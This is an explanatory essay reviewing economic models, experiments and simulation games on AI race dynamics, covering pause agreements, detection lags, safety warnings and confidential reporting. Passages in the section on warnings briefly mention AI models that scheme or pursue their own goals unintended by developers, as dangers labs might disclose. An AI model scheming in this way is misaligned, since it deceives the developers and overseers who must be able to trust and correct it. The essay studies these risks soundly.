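At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses an economic model to examine why such an agreement is hard to reach and what would make it easier.

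Two firms develop a technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. The hazard is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends all profits forever, and it stays the same or rises as the more advanced firm progresses. Only further development is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely keep selling what they have.

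Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm then weighs how much further work would raise its profits against the risk of disaster. Suppose another month of work would permanently raise its profits by 5 per cent. If the chance of disaster in that month is 3 per cent, the firm continues. If the chance is 6 per cent, it stops, but only if its rival stops too.

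This comparison limits how far the race can go. The limit is the point at which a firm level with its rival would no longer want to continue, even if it expected the rival to freeze immediately. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has to go further out of fear of the other. In every equilibrium, the race therefore ends at or before this point.

The floor is the point at which a monopolist would stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a monopolist stops when the hazard reaches about 0.43 per unit of time, but two competitors can continue until it reaches 0.8. Even with perfect information about restraint, firms do not reach the outcome they would choose together, because each ignores the profits that its own progress takes from the other. If both reach the ceiling, both would have done better to stop somewhat earlier.

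Now suppose that news of a stop takes time to arrive. Fudenberg and Koh make this detection lag random, with an average length of 1/ω, so a larger ω means faster news. The news is always true, but until it arrives, a firm cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

The firm that stops first keeps losing customers to its rival until the rival detects that it has stopped. It also still faces the risk of disaster during this lag, because the frontier is still moving. If the average lag is too long, stopping first is never worth it against a rival that races until it detects a stop. There is then an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain, although equilibria in which both firms stop also exist.

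When detection is fast, ruin of this kind disappears, but each firm would still like to stop second, because it has a slightly better product until its rival's stop is noticed. Both may therefore continue past the ceiling, but not for long, since stopping second brings only the extra profit earned during a short lag, while the loss from racing on together stays roughly constant. Under some further conditions, Fudenberg and Koh prove that the expected overshoot is of order 1/ω, where ω is the speed of detection. Once detection is fast, doubling its speed roughly halves the limit on the expected overshoot.

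In Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example, even slow detection can keep racing forever from being an equilibrium. Racing causes a disaster after one unit of time on average, and racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average detection lag is longer than 15 units. If a unit is a year, a firm could wait more than a decade for its rival to notice and still be right to stop first. Safety is so much more valuable than racing in this example that even a small chance of surviving until the rival responds is worth taking. But the result also assumes that each firm is certain the other would respond.

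### Why trust changes the effect of better detection

Fudenberg and Koh then drop that certainty. Each firm might be rational, or it might be a type that never stops whatever its rival does. Trust is the odds that the rival is rational, and the outcome depends on which of three zones it falls in:

- With low trust, neither firm stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- With medium trust, there are two kinds of equilibrium. Rational firms may both stop at once because each expects the other to, or nobody may stop because nobody expects it.
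- With high trust, a firm is willing to stop first if it thinks the race would otherwise continue. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the chance of this has an upper limit that falls with the square of trust. If the odds are twice the level at which this zone begins, the limit is one in four. If they are barely above that level, it is close to 100 per cent and guarantees almost nothing.

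Better detection can move firms out of the medium zone and into the low one. Suppose two firms agree to stop on the same day. Each can keep its word, or keep working until it has confirmation that the other stopped. If confirmation comes slowly, a firm that waits for it may risk disaster for years after its rival has stopped. Faster confirmation reduces that risk, and waiting still protects the firm against a rival that never stops. But if both firms wait, neither stops and the agreement collapses.

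If detection gets faster still, one firm can stop without waiting for the other, because a rational rival will soon find out and stop too.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example of this, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. The table below uses their formulas to value a firm's options in multiples of its current annual profit, again treating a unit of time as a year. The first two columns assume that a rational rival stops on the agreed date. The third assumes that it stops only when it hears that the firm has stopped.

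| Average detection lag | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for confirmation | Stop first | Both race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 12 months | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a lag of 40 months, keeping the agreement is better than waiting for confirmation, so both firms can stop together. With a lag of 12 months, waiting is better, so the agreement fails. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so both firms race to ruin. With a lag of 6 months, neither firm would keep a joint agreement, but stopping first is slightly better than racing. As the average lag shortens, waiting becomes better than keeping the agreement at about 28 months, and stopping first becomes better than racing at just under 7 months.

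In this example, faster detection does limited harm. It rules out early stopping only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7 and 12 per cent. Above that range, an equilibrium with early stopping exists at every speed of detection. If each firm has an 8 per cent chance of being rational, the chance that both are is below 1 per cent, so disaster is nearly certain however good the monitoring is. Other assumptions would give other ranges.

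Still, AI companies seem tempted to wait for proof that others will pause before they do. Hassabis answered a question about what he would do if he knew that everyone else would pause, and nobody at Davos offered to pause first. If many companies make only conditional offers like this, they may need very fast detection of rivals' behaviour before any of them acts.

Trust and detection can make up for each other only to a point. In the same example, a firm that sees less than about a 5 per cent chance that its rival is rational will not stop first, however fast detection is. If the average detection lag is longer than 15 years, even a firm that is certain its rival is rational does not benefit from stopping first. In his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, Jack Clark concluded that a slowdown will require companies to share information about their AI development and outsiders to have tools for verifying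 it. The model supports his conclusion if those tools are very good or trust is already fairly high. It gives less support to the idea that every small improvement in monitoring helps.

### Hidden models and the time to respond

*Racing to Ruin* treats a stop as permanent, but a real company could pause and resume. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can at full speed. Whenever the most advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, it creates a risk of disaster. The firms can avoid this risk by pacing, which means developing AI only as fast as safety research allows.

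Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a company finishes a model and when it releases it, during which rivals cannot see the model. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace development can therefore race unnoticed until it releases the first model it built faster than agreed. If safety advances at half of full speed and the delay is six months, the firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can react.

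The delay matters only when the risk of disaster is intermediate. If the risk is low enough, firms prefer racing and will not pace, however short the delay. If it is high enough, pacing is an equilibrium however long the delay. In between, pacing can last only if the delay is below some limit, because the threat of a renewed race deters cheating only if firms can carry it out soon enough. Racing remains an equilibrium at every delay, so prompt disclosure makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

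This is the most direct argument in these models for showing outsiders what companies have built internally. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and training had begun even earlier. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten this delay. But they assume that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release, while METR and other critics of secrecy worry that a model can be dangerous, and useful to its developer, long before the public sees it.

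Detecting a breach helps little if there is no time left to respond to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. At first, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the halted leader. It gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help shrinks as the gap closes. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months.

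In Gan's example, monitoring can deter cheating at a price both countries will pay only if the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond. After 18.9 months of the pause, the leader has less time than that. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts for the United States and China. Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but not the military secrets it might expose, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Still, a detection lag that is short enough at the start of a pause may be too long two years later.

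### What the assumptions leave out

Most of these games have two players, but frontier AI has at least half a dozen serious competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends a two-player model as a fair description of the United States and China, but accepts that private companies and smaller states may belong in the game too. Adding players can change the results a great deal. For two teams, with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 0 per cent chance of disaster with no information, 33 per cent with private information and 42 per cent with public information. For five teams, the figures are 60, 67 and 67 per cent. In a crowded race, what the teams know about each other hardly matters, because the risk is high in nearly every case.

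In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar threshold in market size. Firms below it can expect to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence, while those above it race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Fudenberg and Koh's ceiling extends to more than two firms if everyone sees every stop immediately, since each firm that stops can count on the next one to follow. With detection lags, a firm that wants confirmation would have to wait for several rivals.

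*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that firms agree on how dangerous each further step would be. Real developers disagree about this, and a firm that thinks the danger is low will keep going after a more worried rival has stopped. That firm may be acting rationally, but to its rival it would look just like the type that never stops. An incident might bring the two firms' estimates closer together, but it might also reveal that a rival has made progress, which complicates the effect of any public warning.

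Even an accurate estimate of the danger might not lead firms to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, a higher hazard always shortens the race, because stopping removes the danger. They also consider a case where existing models remain dangerous after development ends. Stopping then leaves the existing risk in place, so a firm considers how much further development would add to it. Suppose that a firm discounts future profits at 10 per cent a year, and that the annual hazard is 10 per cent and would rise by two percentage points with another year of development. The firm stops once another year would add less than 10 per cent to its profits. If the hazard is already 30 per cent and rising at the same pace, the firm continues until the gain falls below 5 per cent, because it expects less future profit and so loses less from added risk. A frightening incident could therefore prolong the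 race if it convinced developers that existing models already posed a high risk that stopping would not remove.

The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* also depends on the assumption that firms cannot restart once they stop. If they can, the threat to resume could keep them well below the ceiling or keep a race going beyond it.

In these papers' models, a disaster also costs the firms only their own profits. The public has more to lose, so even two well-informed firms may not stop until the public risk is far too high.

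Finally, the players in the main models cannot choose what to reveal. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave this for future work, but AI companies routinely decide which test scores to publish and which models to announce. They can exaggerate their progress to attract investors when they are behind, or keep quiet when they are ahead so that rivals don't try to catch up. The models assume that public information is accurate and covers every player, but product launches reveal much less.

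### Why seeing a lead is different from seeing a stop

Rivals can learn something about a developer's lead from a release, and in Armstrong and colleagues' game, such knowledge can change how much safety the leader can maintain and still win.

In *Racing to Ruin*, information about a rival's progress would be of almost no use. Both firms advance at the same known speed, so each knows how far the other has got if it is still working, but not whether it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh assume that conclusive proof of a stop eventually arrives, but nothing AI companies routinely publish would count as such proof. Even true news of a restriction can mislead. OpenAI's limits on Astra in August, for example, mostly moved computing power to other models.

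Rivals can also see each other's restraint without seeing each other's progress. Inspectors can confirm that a company's training chips are idle without learning how good its models are, although their records may expose other secrets. This might be the best combination in a close and decisive race, because each side could hold back knowing that the other had stopped, and neither would be tempted to cut corners by learning how close the race was.

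Progress and restraint are harder to observe separately when developers agree to slow down rather than stop, as in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The natural way to check that a rival has slowed down is to measure how capable its internal models are, which also reveals how far ahead it is. An evaluator inside the company could reduce this problem by telling rivals only whether the company's models had passed an agreed limit.

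## Formal models: a safety warning that a rival also hears

An AI company that publishes a safety warning helps outsiders protect themselves, but it may also reveal to a competitor that the competitor is falling behind, which makes the decision to publish a hard one. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this dilemma as a game. The paper opens with Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, which warned about software flaws and also showed that Anthropic had built a model able to find them.

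### What a rival infers from a warning

Lab A tests its model and may find evidence of a dangerous capability. It also knows whether it is "advanced", meaning that its research has reached an important milestone. Advanced labs are more likely to find such evidence, but other labs sometimes find it too. A lab that has evidence can publish a warning or stay silent. Labs without evidence cannot fake a warning. If Lab A publishes, defenders act on the warning, for instance by patching vulnerable software.

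The warning contains no test scores or technical details, so Lab B, the rival, learns for certain only that the danger is real. Lab B then either keeps to its planned schedule or chooses pursuit, which means bringing forward its next big research effort.

News of the danger pulls Lab B in two directions. Hurrying now looks riskier, because an accident would hurt both labs. But Lab A is also more likely to be advanced, and Lab B gains more from hurrying if there is a lead to contest. It speeds up only if it puts the probability that Lab A is advanced at u or higher, where

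u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L).

Here v_H is what Lab B gains by speeding up if Lab A is advanced, and v_L is what it gains if Lab A is not. c is the cost of speeding up, and h is the extra loss from accidents that Lab B expects from speeding up once it knows the danger is real.

In Ding's example, v_H is 10, v_L is 0, and c and h are both 3, so u is 0.6. Confirming the danger restrains Lab B, because if it were certain there was no danger, it would speed up at a probability of only 0.3.

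Whether that restraint is enough depends on q, the share of labs with dangerous findings that are advanced. In the example, one lab in five has a dangerous finding, and q is 0.7, compared with 0.1 for the other labs. Lab B at first thinks there is a 22 per cent chance that Lab A is advanced, and keeps to its schedule. If Lab B learned that Lab A had a dangerous finding, picked at random from all such findings, it would raise its estimate to 70 per cent and speed up. If q were 0.6 or less, no warning would make Lab B speed up.

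### Why advanced labs stay silent more often

Labs choose whether to issue warnings, so real warnings are not a random sample. In Ding's model, b is a lab's private return to a public warning, which is the value it gets from lower accident risk plus any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. To issue a warning, the lab has to check its evidence and remove details that attackers could use, which lowers its payoff by an amount that varies between 0 and 12. If Lab B speeds up, an advanced lab loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1, because the advanced lab has a more valuable lead to protect.

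Suppose b is 4. If Lab B ignored every warning, a third of the labs with evidence would issue one, whether or not they were advanced. Seventy per cent of warnings would then come from advanced labs, so Lab B would regret ignoring them. If Lab B responded to every warning by speeding up, only 8 per cent of advanced labs with evidence would warn, compared with 25 per cent of the others. Advanced labs would then issue 44 per cent of warnings, too few to make speeding up worthwhile.

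In equilibrium, Lab B speeds up after 60.61 per cent of warnings. At that rate, 18.18 per cent of advanced labs with evidence issue a warning, compared with 28.28 per cent of less advanced labs with evidence. Exactly 60 per cent of warnings then come from advanced labs, which leaves Lab B indifferent between speeding up and keeping to its schedule. With the same evidence, a lab whose warning would cost 3 to prepare publishes it if the lab is less advanced and stays silent if it is advanced.

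If developers behave like this, the labs with the most valuable leads are the least likely to issue public warnings. A month without warnings is therefore weak evidence that no frontier lab has found anything alarming.

### When rewards for warnings backfire

In Ding's example, defenders who hear a public warning cut the chance of an industry-wide accident by 3 percentage points, and pursuit adds 4 points. A warning therefore lowers the risk on average if it triggers pursuit less than 75 per cent of the time. When b is 4, each warning lowers the risk by about 0.6 points on average. But only about 4 per cent of projects lead to a warning, so the overall risk falls by 0.0244 points from the 3.6 per cent it would be without warnings. When b is 7, labs issue more warnings, but each one triggers pursuit and adds 1 point of risk, so the overall risk rises by 0.0767 points.

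These two cases differ only in the outside reward. With no reward, b is 0.75, pursuit follows about 11 per cent of warnings, and the risk falls by 0.0202 points. Ding proves that voluntary warnings always lower the accident risk when a lab gains only protection from the accident by issuing them. Such a lab would not issue a warning that it expected to make the accident more likely.

A modest reward can still help, because a lab ignores the harm an accident would do to everyone else and so warns too rarely. The safest reward in the example raises b to 2.475. Pursuit then follows 37.5 per cent of warnings, and the risk falls by 0.0394 points, almost twice as much as with no reward. Larger rewards reduce this benefit by encouraging more pursuit, and once b passes 4.95 the warnings do more harm than good. If labs themselves lost more from accidents, the best reward could be zero.

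A company can also benefit from the publicity a warning brings. Ding recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". If a frightening announcement attracts customers or investors, a company may publish it even when it expects rivals to respond in a way that leaves everyone less safe. If Altman's accusation is true, Anthropic's willingness to publish does not show that the benefits outweighed the harm from rivals' pursuit, though this would not prove the announcement harmful. Nor can we infer a net benefit from a company's willingness to publish if the warning mainly protects its own users while rivals' pursuit endangers other people.

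Outsiders could easily miss the damage a large reward does. As long as b stays below 6.6, doubling it doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one triggers pursuit, so the total amount of pursuit quadruples. Yet every warning is still accurate, and 60 per cent still come from advanced labs. Ding recommends comparing public warnings with confidential records of everything that labs found, and comparing what rivals do after a warning with what they had already planned. Without those plans, nobody can tell whether a rival's next training run is pursuit or was already scheduled.

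Another equilibrium weakens the reassuring result about unrewarded warnings. When b is 1 or less, as it is with no reward, every lab may instead stay silent because each expects its rival to treat any warning as proof of a big lead. Ding argues that this silence would not last because less advanced labs lose least from pursuit and so have the most to gain by speaking. A rival should therefore infer that whoever breaks the silence is probably not advanced. This inference requires a very sophisticated rival, and a nervous executive might well conclude that the lab is advanced.

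The result also depends on whether defenders can act on a warning. Companies can patch a software flaw once they know about it. If a lab finds that its model may be pursuing its own goals, there may be little outsiders can do to protect themselves, and in Ding's model a lab with no reward then has no reason to warn them. When defenders can do a great deal, warnings no longer risk backfiring. If public warnings lowered the risk by 5 points rather than 3, they would reduce it on balance even if every warning triggered pursuit.

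### Adding a confidential channel

Ding then lets labs report to defenders through a confidential channel that Lab B cannot see. This channel reaches fewer defenders, so each report lowers the accident risk by 2 points rather than 3 and earns the lab 3.75 rather than 4. An advanced lab that reports confidentially gives up 0.25 but avoids the possibility of pursuit, which would lower its payoff by 3.

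If public warnings triggered pursuit more than 8.33 per cent of the time (0.25 divided by 3), every advanced lab would prefer the confidential channel. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced labs, and Lab B would have no reason to pursue them. Pursuit therefore settles at 8.33 per cent, down from 60.61 per cent. Of the advanced labs that report, about a third do so confidentially and the rest do so publicly. Both kinds of lab report more often than before, and the accident risk falls by 0.1593 points, more than six times as much as with public warnings alone.

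The table compares these arrangements. The figures for compulsory publication, a confidential channel alone, and two channels with a return of 7 are calculated from Ding's formulas. The other figures are Ding's own.

| Arrangement | Lab's private return | Pursuit after a public warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings only, no reward | 0.75 | 11% | −0.0202 |
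| Public warnings only, safest reward | 2.475 | 37.5% | −0.0394 |
| Public warnings only | 4 | 60.61% | −0.0244 |
| Public warnings only | 7 | 100% | +0.0767 |
| Compulsory publication of every dangerous finding | Irrelevant | 100% | +0.2 |
| Confidential channel only | 3.75 | No public warnings | −0.125 |
| Both channels | 4 public, 3.75 confidential | 8.33% | −0.1593 |
| Both channels | 7 public, 6.75 confidential | 8.33% | −0.284 |

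Compulsory publication does worst. Advanced labs can no longer hide their findings, so Lab B knows that 70 per cent of reports come from advanced labs and speeds up after every one. This result would reverse if defenders could reduce the risk by more than pursuit adds to it. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real company, but the ranking still gives some reason to care who receives a compulsory report. If every lab had to report confidentially instead, the risk would fall by 0.4 points, more than under any arrangement in the table.

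When labs can report either publicly or confidentially, large rewards no longer backfire, provided they apply equally to both kinds of report. An advanced lab still gives up only 0.25 by reporting confidentially, so pursuit stays at 8.33 per cent however large the reward. Legal protection counts as a reward in Ding's model. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours for organisations that disclose a risk before anyone has fixed it, since they may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress what they know. In the model, a safe harbour that covered only public reports could increase pursuit, but one that covered both kinds equally would not.

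The benefits depend on secrecy, which is hard to keep in this industry. Ding describes how OpenAI began targeting the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The episode shows that a rumour can be enough to redirect a frontier developer's work. A leaked safety report might not have the same effect, because working on a theorem takes far fewer resources than bringing forward a large training run. Some of the defenders who most need a warning are also rivals, as Google and Microsoft were with Mythos Preview.

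Routine reporting raises similar worries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes in passing that if companies reported how much computing power they gave to internal models, a sudden increase at one could cause others to race. It describes most disclosure risks as small or manageable, and suggests building on an arrangement in which Anthropic showed METR existing internal documents and answered its questions.

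Ding's calculations also leave out politics. Voters never hear of a confidential report, so it cannot create public demand for restraint. If such demand is the main benefit of visible danger, the confidential channel is less attractive than the table suggests.

### When news of progress discourages a rival

Lab B speeds up because it thinks it can still catch Lab A. Ding notes that if the lead were insurmountable, evidence of progress would discourage Lab B instead. Advanced labs would then have more reason than others to issue warnings, since doing so would also help keep competitors away.

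*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) examines more closely when such news discourages a rival. Two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent, and at every moment they choose how much effort to put into research. When both firms know each other's progress, a firm with no breakthroughs works less hard once its rival makes one, while a firm with one breakthrough works harder once its rival has one too. If the firms do not discount the future, Kocourek's equations imply that effort falls by about 30 per cent in the first case and rises by about 75 per cent in the second.

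Kocourek then lets firms either keep a breakthrough secret or prove it without giving away the technology, as Samsung did by publishing a video of a folding phone. A firm reveals its breakthrough immediately only if research is slow and difficult, because its rival will then probably stay behind and discouraged for a long time. If research is easy, a firm expects its rival to catch up soon, so it keeps the breakthrough secret. Once one firm has revealed its breakthrough, the other never reveals its own.

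The size of the lead matters here, as it does for Emery-Xu and colleagues. So far, frontier AI looks more like the contested race in Ding's model. If automated research let one company pull far ahead, its warnings might start to deter the others. But outsiders would have more reason to suspect it of exaggerating, because it would gain from scaring competitors away.

### When the rival doubts the warning

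In Ding's model, Lab B never doubts that the danger is real. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, drops that assumption. Two competing labs each have a private early warning system, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that calls for caution might only want its competitor to slow down, so even evidence shared honestly can look like manipulation.

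A simple calculation, separate from the paper's model, shows how much this suspicion can matter. Suppose a lab initially sees a 20 per cent chance of a serious danger and believes that a competitor that found one would always warn. If the competitor could pick out enough alarming results to issue a warning in half of the cases where there was no serious danger, its warning should raise the lab's estimate only to 33 per cent. If it would do this in only a tenth of such cases, the estimate should rise to 71 per cent.

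Whether that is enough depends on how sure the lab has to be before it acts. In the paper's model, labs set this threshold too high because they fear losing their place in the race. If the lab in the example would act once it was 50 per cent sure in calmer conditions, the more credible warning would persuade it. If competition raised its threshold to 80 per cent, neither warning would. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action, which the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay as it is until something pushes it unusually hard.

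Labs can make the problem worse by choosing which evidence to share. A lab that wants its warnings taken seriously has a reason to publish its most frightening test results and leave out the reassuring ones. Competitors know this, so they trust all of its evidence less.

According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself, presumably because the rival would soon catch any exaggeration. This limits what warnings can achieve, since a rival that close gains only a little time from being told. A lab years from discovering the danger could gain much more, but it has the least reason to believe the warning.

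The companies' behaviour gives critics more reason to doubt them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios in September 2026, accused tech companies of a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. Those audits are one way outsiders could have checked the company's warnings, so opposing them particularly damages its credibility. OpenAI can point to its voluntary reporting scheme in response.

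People usually find a warning easier to believe if the speaker loses something by giving it. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that month, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Someone who gives up a job at a leading company is harder to accuse of marketing than a chief executive with a product to sell. But a rival could accept that Coxon was sincerely worried and still think the danger was small.

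### Belief, doubt and the decision to race

Both models end badly, but for opposite reasons. In Ding's model, the rival believes the warning and speeds up because of what it implies about the sender's progress. In the early-warning model, the rival suspects that the evidence is inflated and does nothing about the danger.

Which of these is more likely depends partly on the kind of evidence. A company that says its model can break into a web browser can show the browser's maker how the model did it, and the maker can check. Evidence that a model is scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) usually depends on test results that other experts could interpret differently. The early-warning paper addresses this harder case with a procedure for scoring warnings that builds on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) about scheming. Rivals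 might therefore believe a company's claims about hacking but doubt its claims about scheming.

A rival could also dismiss the company's safety warning as marketing but still believe its claims about progress. Neither model covers this response, which may be the most dangerous one. In Ding's example, Lab B needs to be 60 per cent sure that Lab A is advanced before it speeds up despite a confirmed danger. If Lab B were certain that the danger was invented, it would need to be only 30 per cent sure.

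*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* raises the further possibility that a rival could fully believe a warning about the danger and still race exactly as before. In its model, a catastrophe would ruin both players whoever caused it. When each player compares the payoff from deploying first with the payoff from coming second, the loss from a catastrophe is the same in both cases and cancels out. A bigger catastrophe therefore does not make either player wait, and a smaller disaster that served as a warning shot would not either, because the winner would still take everything.

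This conclusion depends on the assumption that a player cannot make itself safer by holding back. In Ding's model it can, because pursuit adds to the accident risk, so confirming the danger makes Lab B more cautious. A warning may also do more good before competitors have committed themselves. *Strategic Preemption* cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players decide before the race begins whether to cooperate, and cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

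Outside verification can convince a sceptical rival that a safety warning is true, but that rival may then decide to race harder. An evaluator could examine a lab's evidence and confirm to its rivals that a danger was real, without passing on any test scores or technical details. Rivals could then believe the warning without being close to finding the danger themselves. Lab B receives almost exactly this kind of warning in Ding's model, and the lab still speeds up if dangerous findings are common enough among advanced labs.

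In Ding's model, Lab B can only keep to its schedule or speed up, so the model cannot show whether a believable warning would ever persuade it to slow down or spend more on safety. Research on computer security gives some reason for hope. Ding cites August and colleagues (2025), who show that sharing information about cyber threats can lead competitors who had thought the risk was low to invest more in their own resilience. Unlike protecting its own systems, however, slowing down requires a lab to give up its place in the race.

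## Experiments, simulation games and opinion surveys

Formal models describe what perfectly rational players would do. To find out what people do, researchers have paid volunteers to play simplified races, had students and AI professionals play presidents and chief executives, and surveyed public opinion. Only the surveys can provide much evidence about political will.

### A race between paired volunteers

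In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and 340 of them finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant's. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

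Players earned points worth two pence each. A safe player earned 1 point in a round if the rival was also safe and 0.6 if the rival was unsafe. An unsafe player earned 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. But most of the money was in the 100-point prize, which went to whoever had taken the most steps, or was split in a tie.

Unsafe development also carried a risk of a setback that wiped out all of a player's earnings from the race. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. It equalled the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. If the maximum was 60 per cent, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing these earnings.

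The table shows what the rules imply for a race of nine rounds, which is the expected length. It also shows how often players chose unsafe development from the second round onwards. The middle columns give one player's expected earnings in points.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | One unsafe round against an always safe rival | Both always unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
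| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 | 56% |

A single unsafe round was very tempting because a lead of half a step won the whole prize. This makes the game as decisive as Armstrong and colleagues' model. If both players chose unsafe development every round, they did far worse at the two higher risk levels than if both had stayed safe. Even so, players chose unsafe development more than half the time.

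Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in a preregistered plan that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but they found no difference. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict how they raced either. The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, was about eight percentage points more unsafe than the others. But this group played months after the others and had a different mix of nationalities, with South Africans making up 69 per cent of it, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. After adjustment for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

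The rival's previous move seemed to matter more. In one analysis, a player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe development after the rival played safe would have about a 70 per cent chance after the rival played unsafe. Some of this difference may exist only because certain pairs were more reckless throughout. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows for such differences between pairs, the chance rose from 50 to 57 per cent for a player who had been safe in the previous round. This effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

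The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step behind raised a 50 per cent chance of an unsafe choice to about 57 per cent. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis ignored players' first moves. After making an unsafe choice themselves, players tended to be more likely to make another if they were ahead. On average across all these situations, players who were ahead looked slightly less careful than those behind.

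The comparison is also flawed because players could get ahead only by choosing unsafe development more often than their rivals, so the leaders were disproportionately people who liked taking risks in this game. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would separate the effect of being ahead from the effect of liking risk. All the results about position and rivals' moves came from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after their main predictions had failed.

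In every group, players could see their rival's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so the experiment did not test the effect of visibility. It therefore can't show whether public rankings of AI models would make companies reckless by revealing that they are behind. Testing this would require hiding some of the information about rivals from half the pairs.

The results hint that different kinds of visibility could have different effects. Public benchmarks show a developer's position but reveal little about how careful it has been, and in the experiment the rival's conduct predicted players' behaviour better than position did. If companies behave similarly, news that a competitor has cut corners could lead others to do the same, even if it doesn't reveal who is ahead, and credible news of a competitor's caution could make others more careful. But the players were strangers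 competing for a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. An AI company that expects a rival's accident to harm everyone has another reason to want both of them to be careful.

### What players did in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of AI that could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Two teams usually represented the American and Chinese governments, and two represented technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represented two years, a team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort between projects, and it could keep either decision secret.

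Most games had 8 to 12 players. Think tanks, university courses, student groups and AI companies held sessions, and five took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI is common. In at least 39 of the games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Teams that did not know how far a rival had progressed often tried to find out by hacking. When research was secret, a team's chance of winning often depended on whether it could break into its rivals' systems or keep them out of its own. Governments also used traditional methods, such as bribing employees. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of trained models or research secrets among the most common events in all the games. Some teams learned only near the end of a game that a rival had stolen the work they had been doing throughout it.

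Even when all research was public, a race between the companies "almost always" followed. In quite a few games, the side that was behind learned of the leader's progress from published research or spying, then attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The models in earlier sections mostly let a laggard cut corners or speed up. A real state could also try sabotage, which makes news of a rival's lead more dangerous than those models imply.

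One observation suggests that visibility may be stabilising. Building up armed forces seemed less destabilising than building up hacking capabilities, and the facilitators thought this could be because armies grow in public while hackers can prepare in secret. They also noted that players seemed to regard hacking as a smaller breach of international norms than the use of force, which could explain part of the difference.

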